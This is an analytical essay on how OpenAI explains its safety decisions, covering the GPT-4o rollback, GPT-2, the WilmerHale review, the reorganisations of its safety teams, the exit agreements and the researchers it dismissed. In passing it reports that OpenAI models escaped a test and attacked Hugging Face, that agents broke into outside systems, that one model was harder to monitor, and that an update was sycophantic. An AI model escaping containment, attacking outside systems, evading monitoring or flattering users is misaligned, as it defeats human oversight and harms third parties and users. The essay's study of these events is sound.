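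The testers' warning was also vaguer than later retellings can suggest. None of the testers explicitly reported sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI did not disclose how many had doubts or what they wanted done. It described the decision as whether to withhold the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". That description makes launching sound fairly reasonable, but it omits other options, such as extending the trial or asking the testers to work out what was bothering them. OpenAI's planned improvements included an optional early release to volunteers, so it evidently saw afterwards that there were choices between launching and withholding.

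OpenAI mentioned no deadline, competitor or business reason for launching on 24 April. There may have been none, since this was one of a series of updates and OpenAI had expected it to be subtle. In that case, waiting another week would have done little harm, which makes the decision harder to defend. If there was such a reason, OpenAI left out one of the main causes of its mistake.

OpenAI's account also didn't reveal who made the decision to launch. It blamed the technical fault on changes to the model, and said only that "we" decided to launch. Readers can't tell whether a product manager, a committee or the chief executive made that decision, or whether the person who decided had heard the testers' doubts directly.

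In its first post, a few days earlier, OpenAI had left out much more. It blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and added that one default personality could not suit 500 million weekly users. It did not mention the testers or the decision to launch despite their doubts. If OpenAI had published only that post, outsiders would have had no particular reason to suspect that anyone had noticed a problem before the release.

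### How OpenAI retold the release of GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early language model that could write a few coherent paragraphs, but withheld the full version. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in March 2025, two months before the GPT-4o post, attributed that decision to a theory the company no longer held.

OpenAI wrote that it used to expect AGI to arrive in a sudden jump. If that were true, a company could learn little from present systems about the dangerous one to come, and the best it could do was practise by treating present systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". OpenAI gave GPT-2 as the example of this caution. By 2025 it expected gradual progress, in which people learn how to make each system safe by using the one before. It calls releasing models to learn from them "iterative deployment".

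Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who was closely involved in the GPT-2 release, publicly objected to part of the statement. Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* that Brundage praised most of it but argued that nothing about the 2019 decision depended on expecting a sudden jump. OpenAI had released GPT-2 in steps and shared what it learned at each one, so he considered the release an early case of iterative deployment. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's request for comment.

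The original announcement supports Brundage on the main point. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) gives misuse, such as fake news articles, impersonation and automated spam, as the reason for withholding the model. It doesn't mention AGI or a sudden jump, and a worry about spam doesn't require any theory of how AGI will arrive. OpenAI may have had other reasons that it didn't publish, but the 2025 statement also gives "malicious applications" as the concern.

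OpenAI's account has some basis, because the 2019 decision was partly practice for the future. At the time, OpenAI called it an experiment, admitted that it was not sure the decision was right, and hoped it would help researchers agree on when to publish powerful models. It also thought that safety concerns might grow over time, which fits gradual progress at least as well as a sudden jump.

Brundage's account is also slightly oversimplified. In February 2019 OpenAI released a much smaller version of GPT-2 and promised to discuss its strategy again in six months, but did not announce a plan to release the larger versions one by one. The term "staged release" first appears in an update that May. From then on, the record matches his description closely. OpenAI released a medium-sized version in May and a larger one in August, and *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*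 (Solaiman et al., 2019) explained that the gaps between releases allowed time to study risks and benefits as the models grew.

The August release also shows that OpenAI came to base its caution on evidence. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* reports that researchers at Cornell found 72 percent of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real New York Times articles. OpenAI wrote that such results made it more cautious about releasing language models. It was already learning from a released system, which its 2025 statement presents as the newer approach.

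Brundage had co-written both the February announcement and the May update, so he knew the reasoning well, but he was also defending his own work. The announcement is better evidence than his later account or OpenAI's because it dates from before anyone knew how GPT-2 would turn out. Hindsight bias may explain OpenAI's account, since GPT-2 looks weak beside later models and did no great harm.

The disagreement matters because OpenAI's account of the history supports its policy of releasing models steadily. Brundage feared that OpenAI was setting up a burden of proof under which it would keep releasing models unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. OpenAI's statement partly addresses this concern, since it also includes the principle that the best time to act is before risks fully materialise. Still, admitting that it was once too careful does little harm to a company that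 wants to keep releasing models, so this admission deserves less credit than OpenAI's admission about GPT-4o.

Even if the caution over GPT-2 was a mistake, the lesson for later models is unclear. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when each release differs little from the last, a condition that may not last. Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that when a technology is improving exponentially, people who wait until they can see its effects will respond too late.

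### The WilmerHale review

OpenAI's account of the November 2023 board crisis came through a review by an outside law firm, WilmerHale. After Altman returned, the new board formed a committee of two directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, to oversee the review, and they chose the firm (OpenAI, 2023). Both had joined the board as part of the settlement that brought Altman back, so a finding that he should not have returned would have been awkward for them too.

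WilmerHale examined more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including members of the old board. In March 2024 OpenAI released a summary of about 400 words, roughly half of it findings. OpenAI did not publish the report itself, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024). Outsiders could therefore read the committee's account of the lawyers' conclusions, but not the evidence behind them.

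WilmerHale found that the old board dismissed Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. If that is right, it counts against the popular theory that the board fired him over a dangerous product. WilmerHale also concluded that the board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

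The summary does not describe that conduct. When the old board dismissed Altman, it accused him of not being "consistently candid" with it, as Fortune (2023) reported. The summary omits this accusation, so readers who don't look up the old board's statement won't learn that its complaint was about honesty. WilmerHale concluded that the statement "accurately recounted" the board's decision and reasons. This means only that the directors gave their real reasons, and it leaves open whether they were right about Altman. The conclusion about removal is also narrow, because conduct can justify a dismissal without requiring one.

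The summary is far more specific about the old directors, most of whom had left. They acted in a hurry, without warning important stakeholders, investigating fully or giving Altman a chance to respond. These serious faults help to explain why the dismissal was reversed, but the summary does not describe what the board was reacting to.

Taylor was a little more generous to the old board when he spoke to reporters. OODA Loop quotes him as saying that the directors had acted in good faith, a phrase missing from the written summary. He also described a loss of trust in both Altman and Greg Brockman, while the summary mentions a loss of trust only in Altman. Gerut (2024), in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*, described the board as trying to move on from a tumultuous period, and a short summary suited that aim.

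OpenAI has respectable reasons for keeping the full report private. Employees who complained about Altman would not want their interviews published now that he is chief executive again, and future witnesses would be less frank if OpenAI published them. Publishing its lawyers' findings could also make it harder for OpenAI to keep related legal advice confidential in a lawsuit. These reasons justify withholding the interviews and documents, but they are weaker reasons for omitting a single sentence on whether Altman had been candid. Even that sentence, though, could have provoked a legal dispute with him or the former directors.

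### OpenAI's reasons for reorganising its safety teams

When OpenAI closed or merged safety teams after May 2024, it usually explained itself in a memo to staff or a short reply to a reporter. *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, an article on the technology news site TNW, reports no official reason for two of the closures. The AGI Readiness team ended in October 2024, when its leader, Brundage, resigned. OpenAI disbanded the Mission Alignment team in February 2026 after 16 months and gave its leader, Joshua Achiam, the title of "chief futurist".

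A leader's departure is an ordinary reason to close a small team built around one person. It could explain the end of AGI Readiness, though OpenAI could also have appointed a successor. Achiam's departure can't explain the end of Mission Alignment, because he stayed at the company until that summer.

OpenAI gave fuller reasons when it reorganised its safety teams in July 2026. Its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving, and it put the teams under Mia Glaese, who became vice-president of research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that safety work needed "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. He gave a more practical reason to Wired, quoted by Gizmodo, saying that safety work had become harder to coordinate because OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them more often.

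Chen's argument is strong. A safety team that first sees a model just before launch can only approve it or try to stop it, and stopping it that late is hard. A team involved from the start can change the model while changes are still easy to make. With the GPT-4o update, for example, testers raised doubts late, and OpenAI gave more weight to favourable numbers. Shorter release cycles also leave less time for a separate inspection at the end.

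Critics, however, argued that a safety team inside the research department has less independence and power to delay a product. Chen's remarks to Wired do not establish whether they are right. Chen treated faster releases as something safety staff must adapt to, although OpenAI itself sets the pace. Gizmodo acknowledged that it had no direct evidence that the company was cutting back safety procedures to release products faster.

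Later that summer OpenAI and the press disagreed over whether the company had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had done so at the end of July, weeks after its models had escaped a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. TNW repeated the story in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), then added OpenAI's denial on 18 August and admitted that it should have asked for comment first. OpenAI's spokesperson said that the team still existed, with separate leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to the interim head of safety, Saachi Jain. The Financial Times had described much the same division of work, so the dispute was mostly about whether specialists in separate groups under one manager still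 count as a team.

According to TNW, OpenAI called the change "streamlining" ahead of an expected share sale. A stronger argument for it is that a central risk team's warnings can be filed and forgotten, while specialists who sit beside the engineers can act on what they find. In early August OpenAI also slowed the release of its next model after finding that the model's hacking abilities had reached a critical threshold, so someone there could still hold a model back. But OpenAI did not disclose who made that decision, so outsiders can't tell whether the new arrangement worked or a senior executive stepped in.

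OpenAI gave similar reasons for two reorganisations of its safety staff. In May 2024 it said it was integrating the Superalignment team more deeply across its research, and in July 2026 Chen again cited integration as the benefit. He may have been right to want it both times, but neither explanation covers what had gone wrong in between. If the earlier merger had given safety staff a proper role in decisions, it is unclear why they needed a new structure to get one.

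### Which omissions recur?

OpenAI most consistently leaves out who made the decision that went wrong. It attributes its mistakes over GPT-4o and GPT-2 to "we", and WilmerHale's criticisms are of "the prior Board". Individual names appear mainly in announcements of appointments and expressions of confidence. Chen is a partial exception because he put his name to a disputed reorganisation, but he did not admit an error.

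Staff privacy is a good reason for some of these omissions. Engineers often leave names out of postmortems so that colleagues will report problems without fear of punishment, and a junior employee should not be publicly blamed for a bad launch. Privacy matters less for senior executives, who are paid partly to answer for such decisions. OpenAI could at least disclose how senior the decision-makers were without identifying anyone junior. Privacy can also hide the real reason for a departure. In *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*, one source told Axios that people thought the executives who left in summer 2026 were underperforming and overdue to go, while Brockman publicly described a change of corporate focus. If the source was right about some of them, a decent employer still would not announce that they had underperformed.

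Official retrospectives leave out commercial pressure as a cause of error nearly as often. OpenAI gave no business reason for the timing of the GPT-4o launch, and its 2025 safety statement presented releasing models as a way to learn about safety without mentioning that releases also bring in money. The WilmerHale summary mentions OpenAI's finances only to rule them out as a cause of Altman's dismissal, and it omits the staff revolt that made his return so hard to refuse. OpenAI has been much less willing to name commercial pace as the reason for a mistake than to discuss it when explaining a reorganisation, as in Chen's remark about faster releases and the talk of "streamlining".

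Legal caution is a more plausible explanation here than the informational one from the shareholder letters, because OpenAI's managers know their own deadlines and sales targets better than anyone outside. By July 2026, according to TNW, 42 state attorneys general were investigating the company and it had confidentially filed for a stock market listing. A written admission that it had rushed a product to beat a competitor would help anyone suing over harm from that product. But OpenAI took a similar risk when it said the GPT-4o launch was the wrong call, so legal caution evidently doesn't prevent every damaging admission.

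Official retrospectives admit rejected warnings less consistently. OpenAI disclosed the GPT-4o testers' doubts only in its second retrospective. The WilmerHale summary mentions "management and governance issues" brought to the old board but does not describe them. Altman and Brockman's reply to Jan Leike also left out the refused requests for compute.

OpenAI has been most open about the alternatives to a decision when it no longer had to defend that decision. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, it discussed the option of not releasing it, and the WilmerHale summary makes clear that the old directors could have held a fuller inquiry. When it explained the 2026 reorganisations, which its current managers still supported, it did not publicly set out the case for keeping safety teams separate or say why it had rejected that case. Official retrospectives are therefore likely to be more useful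 about decisions an organisation has reversed than about those it is still carrying out. These few texts all come from one company, so the pattern may be OpenAI's own habit. Anthropic's revisions of its safety policy offer a chance to see whether another company does the same.

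## What do departing staff leave out, and what were they barred from saying?

Former employees can often fill gaps in an official retrospective because they may know who made a decision, who objected and how much a deadline mattered. Until May 2024, though, OpenAI used exit contracts to threaten departing staff with the loss of equity they had already earned if they criticised the company. OpenAI then dropped the threat, so later accounts show what former staff leave out even when they are free to criticise.

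### How the exit agreement worked

Kelsey Piper, a reporter at Vox, exposed the agreement in May 2024, the week that Sutskever and Leike left.

Many OpenAI employees had earned much of their pay as vested equity, issued as "units". When they left, OpenAI sent them a termination letter. In the version that Vox published, people with vested units were "required to sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days" to keep those units. A release of claims is a promise not to sue. The exit papers also contained a non-disparagement clause, which barred former employees from criticising the company for the rest of their lives.

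Another term kept the agreement secret. "Even acknowledging that the NDA exists is a violation of it," Piper wrote, in a passage Willison reproduced. Anyone who refused to sign, or signed and later broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, which she thought was likely worth millions of dollars. In return for signing, OpenAI offered only equity that people had already earned. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take away vested equity was "egregious and unusual", Business Insider reported.

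Someone under an ordinary ban on criticism can tell a reporter that a contract prevents them from commenting. OpenAI's former staff could not safely say even that, because the terms were also secret, so outsiders could not tell a contented former employee from a silenced one. OpenAI had used these terms since at least 2019, so if someone left between then and May 2024 and said nothing, their silence is almost no evidence of what they thought.

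Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who quit in April 2024, refused to sign and described the terms to Piper. He risked losing nearly $2 million in equity, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). His refusal is therefore unusually strong evidence that he was sincere, but it doesn't show how much he could see of the decisions he criticised.

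### Altman's apology and the documents

*OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces the post Altman wrote in response on the Saturday. He said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. He accepted that the exit papers had contained a provision for cancelling equity and that it should never have been there. He took the blame, but added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have."

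The following Wednesday, Vox published documents that made this harder to believe. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed the letter with the 60-day deadline, and Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the secret agreement. Altman himself had signed papers dated 10 April 2023 that set up the holding company for OpenAI's equity. According to Piper, these gave the company very broad power over what employees had earned.

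Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* concluded that the documents suggested Altman did know. Business Insider wrote more cautiously that Vox's report questioned his claim. The cautious reading fits the evidence better. A chief executive may sign long incorporation papers without studying them, and even if Altman knew that OpenAI could cancel equity, he may not have known that it used this power to make people sign. Emails between him and the staff who handled departures could show whether he did. Whatever Altman knew, two of his most senior colleagues had signed the exit papers, so OpenAI can't plausibly attribute them to a junior lawyer's mistake.

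He said that OpenAI had never taken back any equity, but the threat of losing it could have been enough to make people comply.

Later that month OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled their vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. It said it would not enforce the non-disparagement terms and would remove them from its standard exit papers. The release from those terms did not cover people whose agreements were mutual, meaning that OpenAI had also promised not to criticise them. Senior people were probably more likely to have negotiated mutual agreements, so some of the best-informed former staff may have remained bound.

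Former employees also still owed OpenAI ordinary duties of confidentiality. They could now call the company reckless, but might still face a lawsuit for publishing internal figures to prove it. This gives departing staff a reason to write about culture and priorities in general terms, even when they know the details.

### What former staff said once they could criticise

Four accounts show that what departing staff leave out depends heavily on where they worked. The last two columns are inferred from each person's job and what they said about it.

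| Author | Work at OpenAI | When they left and spoke | Well placed to see | Badly placed to see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Governance research | Left April 2024; gave this interview in August 2024 | Limits on publishing risk research; departures of safety colleagues up to April | Discussions among executives and directors |
| Miles Brundage | Policy research, then senior adviser on AGI readiness | October 2024 | Publication rules; the advice he gave to executives and the board | What executives said about his advice when he was not there |
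| Caitlin Kalinowski | Robotics and hardware | March 2026 | The robotics team; how a major deal looked to staff | Negotiations with the Pentagon |
| David Robinson | Led the writing of safety reports for 12 launches | October 2026 | Evidence collected before launches, and the time allowed for it | Private decisions by top executives |

Kokotajlo's most specific claim, reported by Goldman (2024) in *Exodus at OpenAI*, was his estimate that the number of people working on AGI safety had fallen from about 30 to about 16. That is a loss of about 14, or nearly half. Goldman named ten people who had left, and Kokotajlo is an eleventh, so these names account for most of the loss if all eleven were among his original 30. OpenAI's spokesperson defended the company's safety record, but Goldman did not report any challenge to the figure.

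Kokotajlo counted only people who worked on the long-term risks of very capable systems. The loss would look far smaller if he had included the hundred or more people who, by Leike's estimate, were aligning current models. Kokotajlo had left four months before the interview, so he presumably relied on friends for news of later departures.

His explanation of the exodus is less certain than his count. He thought people were "individually giving up" because they shared his belief that OpenAI was fairly close to AGI and not ready for it, but he acknowledged that he could not speak for them all. He was similarly careful about the board crisis, saying it "felt like" Altman and Brockman had been consolidating power since then, although he had no access to what went on behind the scenes.

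He also described a problem he was closer to, a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI. He said OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff increasingly influenced what was considered appropriate to publish. He did not identify any paper that was blocked or anyone who blocked one.

Brundage gave this complaint some support two months later, when he wrote in the essay announcing his departure that OpenAI's constraints on publishing had "become too much" for him. He had helped write several versions of the company's publication policy and thought some limits were reasonable, so his complaint carries more weight than one from a researcher who had only been subject to the policy.

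Brundage thought that neither OpenAI nor any other leading AI company was ready for AGI, and that the world wasn't either. He doubted that OpenAI's leaders would disagree. He said he had told executives and the board what the gaps were, but he didn't publish a list, so readers can't check whether OpenAI later closed them.

Brundage urged his colleagues to speak up, writing that people almost always overestimate the downsides of raising concerns. This seems at odds with Kokotajlo's description of a chilling effect. Both men could be right if OpenAI tolerated arguments inside the company but restricted what staff published. Brundage was also a senior adviser whose job was to tell executives uncomfortable things, so a junior researcher might have faced worse consequences for doing the same.

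Rosie Campbell, who had worked with Brundage and later testified in court about OpenAI, left soon after him. In her leaving post, she described unease about changes over the previous year and about losing colleagues who had shaped the company's culture. Her post is a useful second impression of the same period, though she and Brundage were on the same small team and may well have formed their views together.

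Kalinowski resigned over one decision, OpenAI's agreement to make its models available inside secure US Defense Department systems. She objected that OpenAI announced the deal before properly defining the limits on the models' use. According to NPR's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026), she accepted that AI had a role in national security, but said that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and lethal weapons that act without human authorisation were "lines that deserved more deliberation than they got".

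OpenAI replied that its red lines ruled out domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, but Kalinowski was mainly criticising how it had reached the agreement. A company can settle on acceptable limits after too little thought. Drafts of the contract and the dates of internal reviews would help to show whether she was right.

Robinson's criticism was the broadest. In an Atlantic essay published on 3 October 2026, he wrote that OpenAI's "culture is broken". He argued that its policy of iterative deployment "guarantees periodic failures", and that those failures grow as the systems become more capable. He wanted AI companies to work like nuclear power stations or busy airports, where layers of backup stop one person's error from causing a disaster. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) collects the passages TechCrunch quoted.

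His most checkable claim was that in three and a half years he never met a colleague with experience of keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. The claim covers only people he met, but he worked on the safety of major launches and would probably have come across such people if they had much influence there. OpenAI could check the claim against its staff's CVs.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, described what the company was doing about dangerous models. He listed improvements to security, training, monitoring and work with outside evaluators, and added that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". His statement did not address Robinson's claims about staffing or the constant rush between launches.

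### Their own part, and the cost of doing otherwise

Departing staff seldom explain their own part in what went wrong. Robinson is the most important case because he led the writing of the documents OpenAI published to explain the safety of its launches. He expressed some regret, writing that perhaps he should have stayed and fought for changes, but that he and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting" that they seldom considered large changes. The passages TechCrunch quoted do not show whether he opposed any of the 12 launches or asked for more time.

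These launch reports, which OpenAI usually calls system cards, describe a model's tests, the results and the safeguards. Robinson's essay doesn't necessarily contradict them. He called the industry's ways of checking whether a model shares human values "coarse", and OpenAI had acknowledged related weaknesses in cards published while he worked there. In the card for o1, a 2024 model, OpenAI warned that its tests probably gave only a lower bound on what the model could do. Turner, Scorah and Koch (2026) pointed out in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that OpenAI also disclosed that its GPT-6 Astra model was harder to monitor.

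A launch report accompanies a model that OpenAI has already decided to release, so it can describe a weak test without addressing whether the company should be building such models at all. Robinson raised that question only after leaving. Drafts of the 12 reports could show whether he had tried to raise it earlier and whether managers removed anything he wrote.

Departure accounts also tend to underrepresent colleagues who disagreed, since people who thought the company was doing well had less reason to resign. Kokotajlo partly corrected for this by mentioning friends who still worked on AGI safety at OpenAI, some of them on projects like those of the old Superalignment team. But he explained the company's prevailing views by groupthink and incentives, which doesn't show that those views were wrong. The friends and audiences of people who leave over safety also reward some opinions more than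 others. Goldman also cited prominent AI researchers, including Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, who thought that fears of AI threatening humanity were overhyped.

Departing staff who formed their views over several years can leave out recent improvements. By the time Robinson's essay appeared, OpenAI had cancelled one model and stopped training its most advanced ones, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Those steps are evidence that the company could slow down, but they also fit his argument, because OpenAI took them only after its agents had broken into outside systems.

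Departing staff give the least attention to the drawbacks of their alternatives. If OpenAI had refused the Pentagon deal, the department might have bought a similar system from Google with fewer limits, or it might have had to wait. Kalinowski was asking for more deliberation rather than a refusal, which might have delayed the deal by only a few weeks. Robinson's alternative has much larger drawbacks, because safety on the model of a nuclear power station takes years of planning, and a company that adopted it alone could fall behind less careful competitors. His call for stronger incentives "from outside the company" partly addresses this, because rules that bind everyone would reduce that disadvantage.

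Some departing staff may hold back criticism for a good reason. Publicly criticising a company puts pressure on it and may help bring about regulation, but can also deter careful people from working there. Someone who thinks OpenAI can still improve might therefore write a kinder farewell than someone who has given up on it. This could explain why Brundage called OpenAI an exciting place for many kinds of work and told colleagues that it needed people who cared about its mission. The company had also offered to support his independent research, which gave him a more ordinary reason to stay on good terms.

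### Do people's reasons change after they leave?

Research on exit interviews suggests that departing workers' first explanations for leaving are often incomplete. Zarandona and Camuso (1985) compared the reasons people gave on leaving with those they gave 18 months later. In the figures textbooks usually quote, the share blaming pay and benefits fell from 38 to 12 percent, while the share blaming supervision rose from 4 to 24 percent. Lefkowitz and Katz (1969) also found poor agreement between exit interviews and later questionnaires.

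The answers may have shifted because people avoid criticising a boss whose reference they may need. Memory also changes, and a former employee who has spent 18 months discussing an old job with friends may have settled on a better story. The shift shows that at least one set of answers is incomplete or wrong, but not which one.

These findings apply only partly to OpenAI. Most leavers have a private exit interview, but only a few publish a resignation essay, usually because they have something critical to say. Their first accounts may therefore be too harsh, rather than too mild as in an exit interview. Still, a researcher who wants another job in a small industry has much the same reason as an exit interviewee to avoid naming a manager. The four accounts fit this, as they criticise priorities, culture and process far more than individuals. Kalinowski expressed "deep respect for Sam and the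 team".

Brundage did become more critical of OpenAI over time. His farewell in October 2024 was friendly, but five months later he publicly accused OpenAI of rewriting the history of GPT-2. OpenAI had published its version of that history in the meantime, so he was reacting to something new and had not necessarily been hiding an old grievance. Kokotajlo told Goldman that he had begun to consider leaving before the board crisis, and that "in retrospect, I should have just done it". Hindsight bias could explain this change of view, because the crisis may have made leaving look like a more obvious choice than it had been.

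### People who leave quietly or stay

Sutskever saw OpenAI's leadership more closely than any of these four authors, but he said much less. As of January 2025, he had still not publicly criticised the company's approach to safety (Fortune, 2025). His confident farewell could reflect real confidence, regret about the board crisis, a private agreement or a wish to concentrate on his new AI company. This evidence doesn't justify counting him as either a satisfied leaver or a critic.

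People who stay are even harder to interpret. The 16 or so AGI safety staff who remained in August 2024 may have thought OpenAI was improving, or that it would behave worse without them. Some may have stayed for their salary or their colleagues. Their views matter in judging whether the company neglected safety, but most current employees can't criticise their employer in public without some risk to their careers. Researchers can interview them anonymously, but readers then can't judge each source's position.

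### The right to warn and the law

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". The letter asked AI companies to stop using contracts to prevent criticism about risks, to support a culture of open criticism, and to create an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and an independent expert body. It also asked them not to punish staff who published confidential information about risks after other methods had failed.

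The last request is the most contentious. A company has to protect trade secrets and security details, and it can't easily let each employee decide when internal reporting has failed. But if staff are allowed to criticise a company but not to disclose evidence, the company can dismiss their criticism as opinion. Letting staff give confidential documents to a trusted outside body avoids much of this conflict.

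Existing law gave the signatories little help. Sayidali and colleagues explain that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal activity, but that the risks that worried these employees were not yet illegal.

California partly closed that gap with SB 53, an AI safety law whose protections took effect in January 2026. It bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or a violation of SB 53. The protection applies only if the employee has reasonable grounds and reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with power over the matter. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel.

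The protection covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics wanted. Someone in Robinson's position might qualify, but a robotics engineer like Kalinowski probably would not. Too little deliberation over a defence contract is also unlikely to count as a catastrophic danger. The law doesn't protect anyone for writing a magazine essay or a social media post, which is how most departure accounts reach the public.

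Even an employee who is protected from retaliation has to show why the company acted against them. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denied. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody could prove retaliation in such a case. Outsiders would find it about as hard to rule out retaliation.

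They urged Congress to pass broader protection for AI whistleblowers. The following month, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI said it had "parted ways with three individuals" for mishandling sensitive information outside company procedures. The Wall Street Journal identified them as Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. All three worked on safety, and two had helped investigate the July attack on Hugging Face.

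A week later, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published their answer in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They denied acting outside their jobs and leaking a story to The Information about a supposed new design that would make OpenAI's models harder to monitor. The table combines their letter with the reasons the three say OpenAI gave them, which Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, and Koch and his co-authors reported.

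| Researcher | Relevant work | Reason they say OpenAI gave | Their answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator investigating the Hugging Face incident | How he communicated with METR; he says OpenAI told him this only verbally | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI was still writing its rules for the investigation |
| Wang | Program manager on the safety team | Access to an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked; she opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes |
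| Balesni | Seeking commitments across companies to keep AI reasoning open to monitoring | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | Executives and directors knew of the work, and he removed sensitive details before sharing material |

OpenAI rejected their account. In a post reported in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), it said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct and violations, but gave no details and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI also denied abandoning its safety commitments, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

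Some evidence supports OpenAI on the narrow question of whether it punished the three researchers for speaking publicly. All three had posted about AI safety in September while still employed. Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and "very happy" that he was allowed to say so, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026). The three also mention a petition on the pace of AI development that 394 OpenAI employees signed. OpenAI therefore had many other targets if it wanted to punish public criticism, but the researchers do not allege that it dismissed anyone for signing.

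Dismissing them over their contact with outsiders would be harder for OpenAI to explain, because on 12 September Altman had called giving independent evaluators "employee-like access" a great idea. If Korbak and Balesni have accurately reported what managers told them, OpenAI dismissed them within weeks of that statement for how they dealt with outside organisations. Koch and his co-authors see this as proof that AI companies can't police themselves, but they campaign for whistleblowers and rely largely on the researchers' version of events. The dismissals could also be consistent with Altman's statement, since a company can want outside evaluators and still dismiss someone for giving them material they shouldn't have.

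The researchers worded some of their denials carefully. They wrote that Korbak "made every effort" to follow OpenAI's policies "as they then stood", which doesn't rule out that he broke an unclear rule. Balesni says he removed sensitive details, which confirms that he shared documents, but the letter doesn't identify the documents or the recipients. Confidentiality may prevent the three from giving these details and, unlike most people who resign voluntarily, they have their own reputations to defend.

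OpenAI has left out even more. It has not published the rules it says the three researchers broke, the information involved or the harm that followed. Employee privacy and possible lawsuits could justify some of that silence, but OpenAI could publish its rules for dealing with outside evaluators without discussing any individual. The researchers asked for such rules in their letter, partly because they believed former colleagues had become afraid to speak. Comparing Korbak's messages to METR with the written policy in force when he sent them would probably settle the allegation against him. Wang's case would depend on email logs and her requests to the IT department, and Balesni's on what he sent and which executives had approved it.

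## What do reporters, critics and courts add, and what do they miss?

Outsiders can't see the messages and email logs that would settle a dispute like the one over OpenAI's three dismissed researchers unless somebody leaks them or a court orders their release. A reporter can learn part of what happened by persuading several insiders to talk anonymously and comparing their stories, as Kahn did for his report on the Superalignment team's compute. A critic can compare an organisation's public promises with what it then did, without needing an inside source. A court can make people hand over private papers and answer questions under oath.

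OpenAI has faced scrutiny from reporters, critics and the courts. Elon Musk's suit against the company went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026.

### A law professor's case against OpenAI

Five days after Leike's resignation thread, Lawfare published Peter Salib's *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* (2024). Salib, who teaches law at the University of Houston, cites no inside source of his own and judges the company by its own words. Altman had signed a statement in 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. OpenAI had also given its non-profit board the power to dismiss the chief executive, and had set up the Superalignment team to prevent disaster, but it disbanded the team ten months later.

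Judging OpenAI by a standard it chose is fair, because the judgment doesn't depend on whether the critic thinks AI is dangerous. It also partly answers Bovens and 't Hart's complaint that failure has no self-evident yardstick. But Salib also concluded that the company had stopped taking catastrophic risk seriously, which is a claim about motives, and most of his support for it came from people who had left.

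| Claim in Salib's article | What it rests on | Does it add evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI regarded its own technology as potentially catastrophic | Public statements by Altman and the company | No, but readers can check it without trusting anyone who left |
| The Superalignment team struggled to get compute | Leike's posts | No |
| OpenAI's leaders could not be trusted with AGI | Kokotajlo's public statement | No |
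| The old board doubted that Altman would share "safety-relevant information" | The board's 2023 statement, which complained about his candour in general | No, and the reference to safety is Salib's addition |
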